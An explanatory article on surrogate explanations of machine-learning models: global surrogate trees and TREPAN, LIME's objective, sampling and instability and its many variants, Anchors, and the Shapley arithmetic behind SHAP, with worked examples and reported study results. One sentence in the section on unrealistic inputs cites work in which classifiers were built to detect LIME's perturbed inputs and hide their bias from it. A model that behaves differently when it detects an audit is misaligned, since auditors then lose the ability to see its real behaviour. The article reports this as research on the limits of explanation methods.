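# Surrogate explanations of machine-learning models: how LIME and SHAP work, how widely they are used, and why

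## What a surrogate explanation is

A surrogate explanation explains a complicated machine-learning model using a simpler one that imitates its outputs. The simpler model, called the surrogate, might be a decision tree with a few branches or a weighted sum of a few input features. The tools people usually have in mind are LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single prediction, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features. Writers on explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable, often call surrogates the most widely used family of methods for explaining a model after training. Whether they are right depends partly on how "surrogate" is defined, because only some definitions include SHAP.

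### Black boxes and explanations after training

Here, a model is a function, f, that takes input features (a borrower's income, the pixels of a photograph) and returns a prediction. A black-box model is one whose route from input to output a person cannot readily follow. The model may be too complex. An analyst can print out all five hundred trees of a random forest and still not understand how it makes predictions. The model may also be secret. A bank that rents a credit score from a vendor, for example, can only send in applications and receive scores.

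One way to avoid the problem is to build a readable model from the start, such as a short decision tree, which is called built-in interpretability. The alternative is to keep the black box and explain it after training, which is called post-hoc explanation. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), which presents a tool for querying decision trees, sorts post-hoc methods by scope and by the access they need to the model. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why a bank refused a particular applicant, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. A model-agnostic method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, while a model-specific method also needs its internal structure, such as the weights of a neural network.

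Surrogates are post-hoc and usually model-agnostic, and they can be local or global. A decision tree surrogate gives rules, while a linear surrogate gives a feature attribution, which uses the surrogate's coefficients to assign a number to each input feature's contribution to a prediction.

### Fitting a tree to another model

In ordinary training, an analyst looks for a model whose predictions come close to known outcomes. To make a surrogate, the analyst replaces those outcomes with f's predictions and finds the simple model g that best matches them.

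The Society of Actuaries' article *Surrogate Models*, which uses car-insurance pricing as its example, describes three steps for building a global surrogate: train the black box f, run it on a dataset to collect its predictions, and train a readable model g with those predictions as the target. The dataset can be new and needs no labels, since f supplies them. The analyst then checks how closely g matches f, a property called fidelity, before reading g.

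A very small case shows all of this. Suppose f estimates the probability that a borrower will default, and four applicants have missed 0, 1, 4 and 6 payments in the past. For them f predicts 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The surrogate is a tree with a single split on missed payments. Within each of its two leaves the tree predicts the average of f's outputs, because the average minimises the squared error. A split between the second and third applicants gives leaves of 0.15 and 0.85, so the tree predicts 0.15, 0.15, 0.85 and 0.85. The usual measure of fidelity for numerical predictions is

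R² = 1 − Σ(g − f)² / Σ(f − mean f)²

where both sums run over the cases. Each of the four tree predictions is off by 0.05, so the numerator is 4 × 0.0025 = 0.01. The mean of f is 0.5, so the denominator is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.50. That makes R² = 1 − 0.01/0.50 = 0.98: the tree reproduces 98% of the variation in f's outputs. A split after the first applicant would have reached only 0.43, which is why the fitting procedure does not choose it.

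The tree assigns low risk to applicants with few missed payments and high risk to those with many. It loses the small difference that f makes between an applicant with one missed payment and an applicant with none. Two more splits would recover that difference and bring R² to 1, but the tree would then have four leaves for four applicants and would just be a copy of the predictions.

The basic trade-off in designing a surrogate is between fidelity and readability. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses it as minimising the mismatch between g and f plus λ times the complexity of g, which might be the depth of a tree or the number of rules. A large λ favours readability over fidelity. The mathematics does not determine λ, so it has to be chosen by judging how much the reader can take in. There is also no agreed value of R² above which a surrogate is good enough to rely on. An R² of 0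 means that g does no better than predicting f's average every time, and a negative value means that it does worse.

When f outputs classes rather than numbers, fidelity is usually the share of cases on which g and f give the same class. Fidelity is also an average, so it depends on which cases the analyst chose. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures local fidelity by computing R² over artificial points generated around one case, whereas a global surrogate needs the whole dataset. Even if its global average is good, a tree might match f on salaried applicants and do badly on self-employed ones. *Context-Adaptive Inference* therefore recommends reporting coverage, the fraction of test cases on which the local fit is acceptable. State and colleagues report a fidelity for every leaf of a surrogate tree, which is the estimated probability that the black box gives the same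 class as the tree for cases that reach that leaf. They treat high fidelity as a precondition for using such a tree at all, which seems right. This makes "model-agnostic" a slightly generous label, because a surrogate can be fitted to any model but is worth reading only if a simple g can imitate that model.

### Faithful to the model, not to the world

Now suppose the first two applicants in the example defaulted and the last two repaid. Then the black box was wrong about every applicant. The surrogate's R² would still be 0.98, because the formula for R² doesn't use the outcomes.

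An auditor who suspects that a model is bad wants a surrogate that reproduces the model's faults. But a neat tree makes it easy to mistake a description of the model for a fact about borrowers, for example by concluding that missed payments are the main sign of default because the model treats them that way.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how much a surrogate's fidelity to a model can differ from its accuracy on real outcomes. For each dataset, he compared a linear regression fitted to the real outcomes, a small neural network, and a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs. On medical insurance costs, the network had an R² of 0.87 against the true costs, and the plain regression had 0.78. The surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92 to the network but an R² of only 0.67 against the true costs, well below that of the plain regression.

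Part of that result was inevitable, because least-squares regression is by construction the best linear model of the true costs on the data used for fitting, and another linear model can at most tie with it. The size of the shortfall is more interesting. The surrogate missed only 8% of the variation in the network's outputs, and Eshbaugh concludes that whatever gave the network its edge lay in that 8%. His housing data support the same conclusion. He trained on Californian districts in the middle 80% of incomes and then tested on the extremes. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in the middle and in the richest tenth. Yet the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle and 0.086 smaller in the richest tenth. These are small networks on two familiar datasets, so the exact figures should not carry much weight, but one example is enough to show that fidelity does not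 determine which model is more accurate.

He also includes a case where the surrogate fails outright. A network learned the curve y = x·sin(x) almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98, but the best linear surrogate scored about −0.01. The curve is symmetric around zero, so the best straight line through it is nearly flat. An analyst can see from this low fidelity that the surrogate should not be used to interpret the network.

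Two models can also agree on outputs while relying on different inputs, and fidelity does not reveal this. If people who miss payments also tend to have low savings, f might depend on savings while the tree splits on missed payments, with hardly any loss of fidelity. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested something close to this with large language models. They asked whether an open model can stand in for a closed one. Their "surrogate" is a full-sized model not fitted to the other, so it falls outside the definition used here, but their measurements are still relevant. On true-or-false reading questions, they removed one sentence at a time and recorded how each model's output shifted. Across all pairs of eleven models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the outputs and 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences.

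The gap narrowed when they separated the questions by correct answer, and it reversed on questions that both models got right, so some of the high agreement on outputs was just agreement on the answer. The results don't carry over to a tree fitted directly to f, but they do show that matching outputs are weak evidence of matching reasons.

### From engineering emulators to TREPAN

The word "surrogate" had other uses before it came to machine learning. *Global surrogates*, a Packt textbook chapter, calls the term overloaded and notes its use in engineering, statistics, economics and physics. An engineer whose simulation takes a day to run cannot try ten thousand designs, so she runs it on a few hundred and fits a faster function to the results. This function is also called an emulator, metamodel or response surface. She needs it to be fast, even if nobody can read it. In explanation, the black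 box usually runs quickly already, and the purpose of the surrogate is to give people something they can read.

*Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (2025) states, for engineering, that a surrogate is always less faithful than the model that generated it. Fidelity in that paper means closeness to the real system, not to f. The axiom also works as a rule of thumb in machine learning, but it has exceptions. In the richest Californian districts, Eshbaugh's surrogate came closer to the real prices than the network it imitated.

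By the early 1990s, researchers were extracting readable rules from neural networks, mostly with methods that required a particular architecture or training procedure. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, dropped that requirement. Their algorithm, TREPAN, treats the network as an oracle that labels any input submitted to it, and grows a decision tree from those labels.

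In ordinary tree-growing, each split divides the data, so the lower branches rest on very few examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating artificial cases and using the network as an oracle to label them. Before choosing a split, it generates cases that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that point, until it has at least 1,000 cases, real and artificial together. It draws each feature's value from that feature's own distribution in the training data. This is convenient but ignores correlations between features, so some artificial cases may be nearly impossible.

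TREPAN also grows the tree in an unusual order. It expands first the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on them. A node that receives 40% of cases with 80% agreement scores 0.08; a node that receives 10% with only 50% agreement scores 0.05 and has to wait. The splits themselves can take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold", which packs more into each node at some cost to the reader. In the experiments growth stopped at 15 internal nodes at the latest.

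Craven and Shavlik tried this on four classification tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), finding protein-coding regions in DNA, and identifying the party of members of Congress from their votes. As a baseline, they built decision trees directly from the data with C4.5, a standard algorithm at the time.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes, C4.5 | Internal nodes, TREPAN |
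|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

Accuracy is the share of test cases that a model classifies correctly, and fidelity is the share on which the tree and the network agree. The two can differ, as in the promoter row, where the tree gave the correct class slightly more often than it gave the same class as the network.

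On every task, the tree fitted to the network was more accurate than the C4.5 tree fitted to the data, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoters. This seems to contradict Eshbaugh's insurance result, where the surrogate predicted worse than the direct fit. The likely reason is that the direct fits differ in quality. Linear regression finds the best line for the data it has. A tree algorithm picks its splits one at a time, has fewer examples for each deeper split, and ends up some way from the best possible tree, so it benefits from a network that can label any number of extra cases. A surrogate may therefore predict better or worse than a simple model trained on the data, and its fidelity doesn't show which.

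The networks in these experiments had at most 40 hidden units in a single layer, so the experiments did not test how well small trees imitate much larger models. Craven and Shavlik pointed out that TREPAN would work equally well on other opaque systems, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, because it only submits inputs and collects outputs. They were describing what is now called model-agnostic explanation, two decades before LIME.

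### The other families, and two ways of counting

The claim that surrogates dominate depends on how they compare with other explanation methods. Gradient methods use the slope of a network's output with respect to its inputs or internal layers; the most relevant here is Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image behind a prediction. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values and records how much the model's performance drops. Built-in tree importance adds up how much each feature's splits improved the fit during training. Partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. Counterfactual explanations identify a small change to the input that would have changed the outcome, such as a higher income that would have turned a loan refusal into an approval. Concept-based methods test whether a network's internal states correspond to ideas a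 person would recognise, like stripes or wheels, and measure how much those ideas affect the output. Mechanistic methods try to trace the computation inside the network. Chlenski and colleagues note that these methods require full access to the model's internals, which the providers of most widely deployed language models do not give.

LIME's place among these is uncontroversial. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, group together methods that explain with surrogates and name LIME as a popular member, but do not include SHAP. The Alan Turing Institute's *Surrogate Models*, an entry in a catalogue of techniques, lists global surrogates, local surrogates "(e.g., LIME)" and rule extraction. Lecture slides from XMLX define surrogate explainers as methods that construct a readable model approximating the black box around one case, over a group, or everywhere.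 All three sources use "surrogate" to mean fitting a model and reading that model as the explanation.

In a looser usage, a surrogate is any helper from which someone derives an explanation, even one that captures a single aspect of f, such as how much each input contributed. Eshbaugh uses the term this way when he introduces surrogate approximation as a common strategy and gives LIME and SHAP as examples. There is a case for including SHAP, because its output is a set of numbers that add up to the prediction, and one can write such a sum as a small linear model. The numbers are based on the Shapley value, which is a player's average marginal contribution to a cooperative game over all the orders in which the players can join. In SHAP, the players are the input features. Some versions of SHAP even fit a regression to obtain the numbers. Others compute them directly from the structure of a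 tree model, and the word "surrogate" fits those versions less well.

The choice of definition greatly affects any tally of methods in use, so it helps to keep two separate counts. The narrow count includes only methods that fit a simpler model for the user to read, such as LIME and global surrogate trees. The broad count adds every use of SHAP, however the software calculated the values. A hospital study that trains a tree ensemble and prints a SHAP chart belongs only in the broad count.

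## How LIME fits a local surrogate

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, as a way to explain one prediction of any classifier. A simple model, such as a small tree or a short equation, often can't match a black box over a whole dataset. LIME only needs the simple model to match it near one case, where even a complicated function may be close to a straight line.

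### The objective

To explain the prediction for a case x, LIME solves

ξ(x) = argmin L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), over all g in G

The solution, ξ(x), is the explanation. As before, f is the black box and g is a candidate surrogate, which comes from G, a family of readable models such as linear models or decision trees. The function π_x defines the neighbourhood by measuring how close another input is to x. The loss L measures how badly g imitates f in that neighbourhood. Ω(g) is the complexity of g, which for a linear model can be the number of non-zero coefficients. The trade-off is the same as for a global surrogate, except that fidelity now counts only near x.

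Ribeiro and colleagues then chose a concrete form for each part. They let G be the linear models and used the loss

L = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered version of x, and z′ is a simplified description of z that a person can read. The weight of each altered version is

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, controls how quickly the weight falls. An input identical to x has a weight of 1. At a distance of σ the weight is 0.37, at 2σ it is 0.02 and at 3σ it is 0.0001. For Ω they used a hard limit: zero if g has at most K non-zero coefficients, and infinity if it has more. The user therefore never sees more than K features.

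*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) shows that KernelSHAP, one way of computing SHAP values, is LIME's regression with different weights and without the penalty Ω.

### Text, images and tables

Suppose a classifier f outputs the probability that a film review is positive, and we want to explain its prediction for a review with twenty different words. LIME represents the review as a list of twenty ones, one for each word. It then changes some of the ones to zeros, deletes the corresponding words from a copy of the review, runs f on the shortened copy and records the output. After a few thousand repetitions, it has a dataset in which each row contains a list of ones and zeros, a prediction and a weight.

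To fit the linear model to this dataset, LIME first selects K words with the lasso, a regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. It then refits the model to those K words by weighted least squares, without the penalty. A coefficient of −0.21 for "dull" means that, in the local linear model, keeping the word lowers the probability of a positive review by 0.21. Many text models convert each word into a long list of numbers, but the explanation is still in words because LIME switches words on and off.

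For an image, the units are superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels. LIME greys out some of them and keeps the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a photograph of an acoustic guitar that Google's Inception network had labelled "electric guitar" with a probability of 0.32, and LIME identified the fretboard as the main evidence. The choice of units limits what an explanation can contain. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no set of superpixels can explain why, because the tone is everywhere in the picture.

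LIME spends most of its computing time running the model f many times. In the tests reported in "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, explaining a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop with 5,000 samples, while explaining an Inception prediction took about ten minutes.

Tabular data needs more preparation, because a number such as income has no obvious "absent" state. According to *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues, 2019), LIME's code divides each numerical feature into bins. It gives a sample a 1 for that feature if its value falls in the same bin as the case being explained, and a 0 otherwise. For an applicant with four missed payments, the explanation might contain the line "3 to 5 missed payments: +0.2". The coefficient compares being inside that range with being anywhere outside it.

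Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, warn that an implementation can lose properties that a method has in theory. Image LIME is an example of how an implementation can differ from the published method. The 2016 paper describes drawing the number of units to keep at random and then choosing which ones. With twenty superpixels, about one sample in ten would keep at least nineteen. In the image version that Tan and colleagues describe, each superpixel has an independent 50% chance of staying, so only about two samples in 100,000 keep at least nineteen. They give its defaults, which matter a good deal, as σ = 0.25, superpixels from the Quickshift algorithm, and a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the loss, with λ = 1.

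### How wide the neighbourhood is

The word "local" has no fixed meaning in LIME, and a one-dimensional example shows how much depends on it. Let f(x) = x³ and suppose someone wants an explanation at x = 1, where the true slope is 3. Take samples at 1 − h, 1 and 1 + h, with equal weights on the two outer points. The middle sample does not affect the slope of the best line, which is

((1 + h)³ − (1 − h)³) / 2h = (6h + 2h³) / 2h = 3 + h²

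With h = 0.1 the slope is 3.01. With h = 2 the samples are −1, 1 and 3, the outputs are −1, 1 and 27, and the slope is 7, more than twice the true slope at x = 1. If all three points have equal weight, the wide fit still has an R² of 0.80, so an analyst who checked only fidelity might well accept it.

Changing the kernel width has the same effect even when the samples and the black box stay the same. Suppose LIME has drawn five points: 1, 1 ± 0.1 and 1 ± 2. With σ = 0.5, the two distant points have almost no weight and the slope is 3.01. With σ = 2, they dominate the fit, because points far from the centre have more leverage on a line, and the slope is 6.97.

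Both slopes are correct. The slope of 3 describes how the model's output changes when x changes slightly, and the slope of 7 describes the average trend between −1 and 3. A loan applicant who could pay off one small debt needs the slope fitted with a small σ, while one considering a career change may need the slope fitted with a large σ. The usual bar chart of coefficients doesn't show σ, so the reader can't tell which kind of slope it shows.

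### The 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simulated users before testing it on people. The task was to classify 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews as positive or negative. To check whether LIME's explanations were faithful, they trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words were important. LIME recovered more than 90% of these words on average. The test was favourable to LIME because LIME could also return ten words, and a sparse logistic regression is close to the kind of model it fits.

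In another simulation, the researchers added ten meaningless features that correlated with the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then built pairs of random forests that differed by at most 0.1 percentage points in validation accuracy but by at least 5 in test accuracy. A simulated user who distrusted the added features had to pick the better forest from a handful of explanations. Across 800 runs, the user chose correctly more often with LIME than with a baseline that removed influential words one by one until the prediction changed.

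A procedure called submodular pick chose the handful of explanations. It selects a few cases whose explanations together cover as many important features as possible, so that a person with limited time does not read the same explanation repeatedly. Together, these local explanations can also give a rough global picture of the model.

The experiments with people used a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts, but for poor reasons. For example, the word "Posting", from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. On a new set of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was only 57.3% accurate. The researchers trained a second classifier after removing many such words by hand. It was less accurate on the held-out posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages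 (69.0%), so choosing by held-out accuracy would have meant deploying the worse classifier.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with no expertise in machine learning, saw explanations of six posts with six words each and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. There were 100 workers for each combination of explanation method and way of selecting posts. Most workers chose correctly under every combination, and LIME with submodular pick did best. Other workers then improved the bad classifier by marking words to delete. Ten people worked in the first round, and five worked on each resulting classifier in each of the next two rounds, producing 250 classifiers. Each three-round sequence of edits removed about 200 words, took about 11 minutes in total, and ended with a classifier that generalised much better.

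In the best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students 10 of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without LIME's explanations and then with them. Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

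The experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. The flaw was also very easy to see. Together, the human experiments are decent evidence that LIME helps people notice a gross defect they can recognise on sight. They do not test whether the individual coefficients are accurate or whether running LIME again would produce the same ones.

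### Different samples, different explanations

LIME's explanation of a prediction can change when it draws new samples. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest on breast cancer data with 30 features and explained the same prediction 100 times, drawing 1,000 fresh samples each time. Only three features were in the top five on every run. This contradicts Ribeiro and colleagues' earlier claim that LIME is fairly robust to sampling noise, which they based on the kernel giving distant samples little weight.

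The Jaccard index measures how well two lists agree by dividing the number of features they share by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five that share two features score 2/8, or 0.25. Over 20 runs, the top-five lists for the breast cancer case scored 0.59 on average. The scores were lower for a neural network that predicted sepsis from 25 hospital measurements over 24 hours, which gave LIME 600 features to choose from. The lists for two patients scored 0.26 and 0.18. A doctor who ran LIME twice for either patient would typically have seen two largely different lists.

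Their repair, S-LIME, exploits the way the lasso works. The lasso adds features one at a time, and each time it takes the one most correlated with whatever the model has not yet explained. When two features are nearly tied, a fresh sample can reverse their order and change every later choice. S-LIME tests whether the leader's margin is large enough to survive a fresh sample. If it is not, S-LIME increases the number of samples from n to

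n′ = n · (Z_required / Z_observed)²

where each Z is a margin in standard errors. If the test requires 1.64 and the observed margin is 0.82, 1,000 samples become 4,000, and the fit starts again. The breast cancer score rose from 0.59 to 0.85, and the two sepsis scores rose to 1.0 and 0.78. The price is computation. The sepsis runs could use up to 100,000 samples, so an explanation that took one minute with 1,000 samples might take more than an hour and a half. If two features really are equally important, no number of samples will settle their order.

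A simpler approach is to use a very large sample from the start. Dhaubhadel et al. (2020), in *Why I'm not Answering*, used 100,000 altered copies to explain how a classifier labelled each cancer pathology report, and the output was stable when they repeated the process on some of the reports. For images, a theorem in *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) gives a sample size that guarantees a stable answer, but this size grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so doubling the superpixels multiplies it by 128. The number of samples actually needed may be far lower, because the theorem gives only an upper limit.

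*DLIME* (2019) removes the random draw. It groups the training data into clusters, finds the cluster that is most common among the case's nearest neighbours, and fits the linear model to the real records in that cluster, so repeated runs give the same explanation. But the method needs the training data, which a bank that uses a vendor's credit-scoring model doesn't have. Zhou and colleagues add that there may be few records near an unusual case. The explanation might then be stable because it is always fitted to the same unsuitable records.

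BayLIME makes the estimates more stable by combining them with prior beliefs. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME's variants, describes it as a Bayesian linear regression with optional priors. Suppose the prior for a coefficient is 0.1 and carries as much weight as the 1,000 samples. If one run estimates 0.3 and the next 0.4, BayLIME gives 0.20 and 0.25, which halves the gap between the runs. If the true value is 0.35, however, both results are now too low. The user has to justify the prior, and a strong enough prior will make any explanation stable whatever the black box does.

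### A kernel too narrow for its samples

More samples help less if nearly all of them have almost no weight. Tan and colleagues calculated the weights under the image defaults for a picture with twenty superpixels. A typical sample is missing ten of them. With σ = 0.25 and their distance formula, its weight is exp(−160), or about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a sample missing a single superpixel has a weight of only about 10⁻⁷, and such samples are very rare. The weighted errors therefore add almost nothing to the loss, so the ridge penalty dominates and shrinks every coefficient towards zero. The ranking of the superpixels then depends mostly on chance.

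The exact weights depend on the distance measure as well as on σ. With cosine distance, which Ribeiro and colleagues suggested for text, a sample missing half its units would have a weight of about 0.25 at the same σ. But the experiments are consistent with the calculation. On 100 photographs, one from each of 100 classes, Tan and colleagues found that LIME's lists of the top twenty superpixels from different runs had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples. At σ = 0.25 and 0.5, the local R² was close to zero.

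Their framework, GLIME, moves the weighting into the sampling. One version draws samples near the original image more often and then counts them all equally. It has the same target as LIME, and in their tests it gave stable lists with 200 to 400 samples. This stability is less impressive at the narrowest width, σ = 0.25, because by their formula each superpixel stays in place with a probability of about 0.9999999, so 400 samples would almost certainly all be copies of the untouched photograph. A regression on identical images returns the same answer every time but can't show which superpixel matters. The results at larger σ are better evidence, and there too this version needed fewer samples than LIME.

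Another version of GLIME adds a little random noise to the input instead of removing superpixels, so the user also doesn't have to choose what a missing superpixel should look like. That choice can distort an explanation. If LIME blacks out the missing parts, for example, a patch that was already black will seem irrelevant because removing it changes nothing. With noise, however, the user must choose its distribution and size, and Tan and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the radius of the neighbourhood. The explanation also resembles a gradient, since it describes the effect of slight changes in the pixels. Someone who wants to know whether the network would still predict "wolf" without the snow needs LIME's original kind of perturbation.

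OptiLIME, another variant, automatically chooses a σ that balances stability against local fit. Zhou and colleagues point out that it does not make LIME more stable at any given σ.

### Bins and unrealistic inputs

Binning can hide an effect completely. Suppose a model predicts an average default risk of 0.15 for applicants with 0 to 2 missed payments, 0.50 for those with 3 to 5, and 0.85 for those with 6 or more. For an applicant with four missed payments, LIME compares samples in the middle bin with all the others. If half of the others are in the low bin and half are in the high bin, their average risk is also 0.50. The coefficient is then zero, so the chart shows no effect from missed payments even though the model relies on them heavily.

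Binning also adds randomness. LIME draws its tabular samples as bins, but f takes numbers as input. Sokol and colleagues found that the code turns each bin back into a number with another random draw, from a normal distribution fitted to the data in that bin and cut off at its edges. They identify this step as one source of the instability that earlier researchers had noticed but could not trace.

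The bLIMEy framework, short for "build LIME yourself", splits a local surrogate into three interchangeable parts: the readable representation, the sampler and the model that produces the explanation. For a table, a user can sample real-valued records first and bin them afterwards, so bins never have to be converted back to real values. However, the user now has to make choices that LIME makes automatically. The sampler must stay close to the case but still reach inputs for which f gives different outputs, or the surrogate has nothing to learn. Sampling is still random, so reproducing an explanation exactly requires a fixed random seed, which does not make the explanation more accurate.

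According to Sokol and colleagues, turning off LIME's binning makes the neighbourhood much less local, because LIME then samples around the case with a spread taken from the whole dataset.

All these perturbations can also produce inputs that would never occur, as TREPAN's artificial cases can. For example, a row of a table might describe a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The black box was not trained on records like this, so its output for them is a poor guide to its output for real applicants, but the surrogate still has to fit it. Zhou and colleagues cite work in which researchers exploited this weakness by building classifiers that hide their bias from LIME by detecting perturbed inputs.

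DLIME avoids the problem by using real records. Several variants in the survey by Knab and colleagues instead train a generative model on the data and draw more plausible samples from it. Someone then has to train and check this second model, and any mistakes it makes about what is plausible will carry over into the explanation.

### When no straight line fits

Sometimes the surrogate is too simple even when the samples are fine. Suppose f gives the review "not bad" a 0.8 probability of being positive, and gives 0.3 to "not" alone, 0.1 to "bad" alone and 0.5 to an empty review. These are the only four inputs LIME can create, so drawing more samples can't improve the fit. If the four inputs are weighted equally, the best linear model has a coefficient of 0.25 for "not" and 0.05 for "bad", and its R² is only 0.24. The fit is poor because a linear model of the individual words can't represent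 how their meaning changes when they appear together.

Ribeiro and colleagues foresaw this and suggested reporting how well the surrogate fits with each explanation. They also noted that a user could compare several families of surrogate and choose the best fit. A small decision tree, which bLIMEy supports, would capture "not bad" with a split on each word.

They later proposed Anchors, which explains a prediction with a rule instead of coefficients. For the review above, the rule might be "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', the prediction is positive". The method builds candidate rules from features of the case and uses perturbed samples to judge their precision and coverage. Precision is the share of samples satisfying the rule that receive the same prediction as the original. If 1,000 altered versions of a longer review keep both words and the model still classifies 950 of them as positive,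 the rule has a precision of 95%. Coverage is the share of all inputs to which the rule applies.

Unlike a list of coefficients, a rule states where it applies. However, raising a rule's precision tends to reduce its coverage. Adding a third word to the rule may raise its precision to 99% but leave it applying to almost no other review. A reader also learns only that the two words are enough for a positive prediction, not how much each contributes. Anchors still belongs in the narrow count because the user reads a simple model in place of f, although that model covers only part of the input space.

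### What remains unsolved

A table in the survey by Knab and colleagues lists 48 variants of LIME, with 20 labelled as addressing stability, 23 as addressing fidelity and only 3 as addressing speed alone. Partly because code is available for only about half of them, many papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME. Papers that also compare it with other variants usually pick S-LIME or BayLIME, whose code is public. There is good evidence that many variants improve on the 2016 version in some respect, but very little on which is best, so it is understandable for an analyst to install plain LIME.

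The choice of readable units also remains unsettled. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested different ways for LIME to divide a page, changing nothing else about the method. They used invoices, budgets and forms, and a neural network that sorts scanned documents. They compared Quickshift and SLIC, which are superpixel algorithms designed for natural photographs, with boxes around each piece of text, regular grids, and combinations of boxes and grids.

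| Regions | Consistency between runs | Local R² | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and one background region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

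Consistency is the average rank correlation between repeated explanations. Insertion starts from a blank page and restores regions in order of importance, so a high score means the top regions quickly bring back the prediction. Deletion removes regions in the same order, so a low score means the prediction quickly collapses.

Text boxes did much better than either superpixel algorithm on every measure. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to regions that match the structure of a document, but the number of regions seems to matter at least as much for consistency. The most consistent division was a plain 4 × 4 grid that does not follow the text, while text boxes combined with a fine grid were less consistent than SLIC. Text boxes with a single background region had the highest R² in the table, 0.571, but one of the lowest insertion scores, so a good fit did not guarantee a correct ranking.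 Even that fit left more than 40% of the local variation in the network's output unexplained.

The choice of regions can decide whether an auditor finds a fault. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that reveal their category, and earlier studies had shown that classifiers rely on them. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents and found that LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region in 15. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15. An auditor who read only the top five SLIC regions would have missed the code in the other 10, where its average rank was about 39. They selected the 15 documents because the text boxes had found the code, so the comparison could not reveal cases where only SLIC found it.

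## How SHAP assigns credit, and when it is a surrogate

The numbers in a LIME explanation depend on settings that nobody has a principled way to choose, such as the width of the neighbourhood. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, instead began by listing properties that a good division of a prediction among its features should have, and showed that only one division has them all. They named their method SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. In the early 1950s he worked out how players who earn a payoff together might share it, and statisticians were using his rule to divide up the fit of a regression long before SHAP.

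### Sharing out a prediction

Suppose a model scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 for their risk of default. It uses two features, missed payments (feature 1) and low savings (feature 2). One applicant has both and scores 60. To divide this score between the features, we also need the model's output when one or both are unknown. Say it outputs 10 when neither is known, 30 when only feature 1 is known, and 20 when only feature 2 is known.

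The amount that each feature adds depends on which comes first. If feature 1 comes first, it raises the score from 10 to 30 and earns 20, and feature 2 earns the remaining 30. If feature 2 comes first, it earns only 10, and feature 1 earns 40. Neither order has a better claim than the other, so Shapley's rule averages them:

φ₁ = (20 + 40) / 2 = 30

φ₂ = (30 + 10) / 2 = 20

Together with the starting score of 10, these add up to 60. For n features the rule is

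φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the set. The first is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three features, for example, each feature comes last in a third of the orders, so what it adds to the other two counts for a third of its credit.

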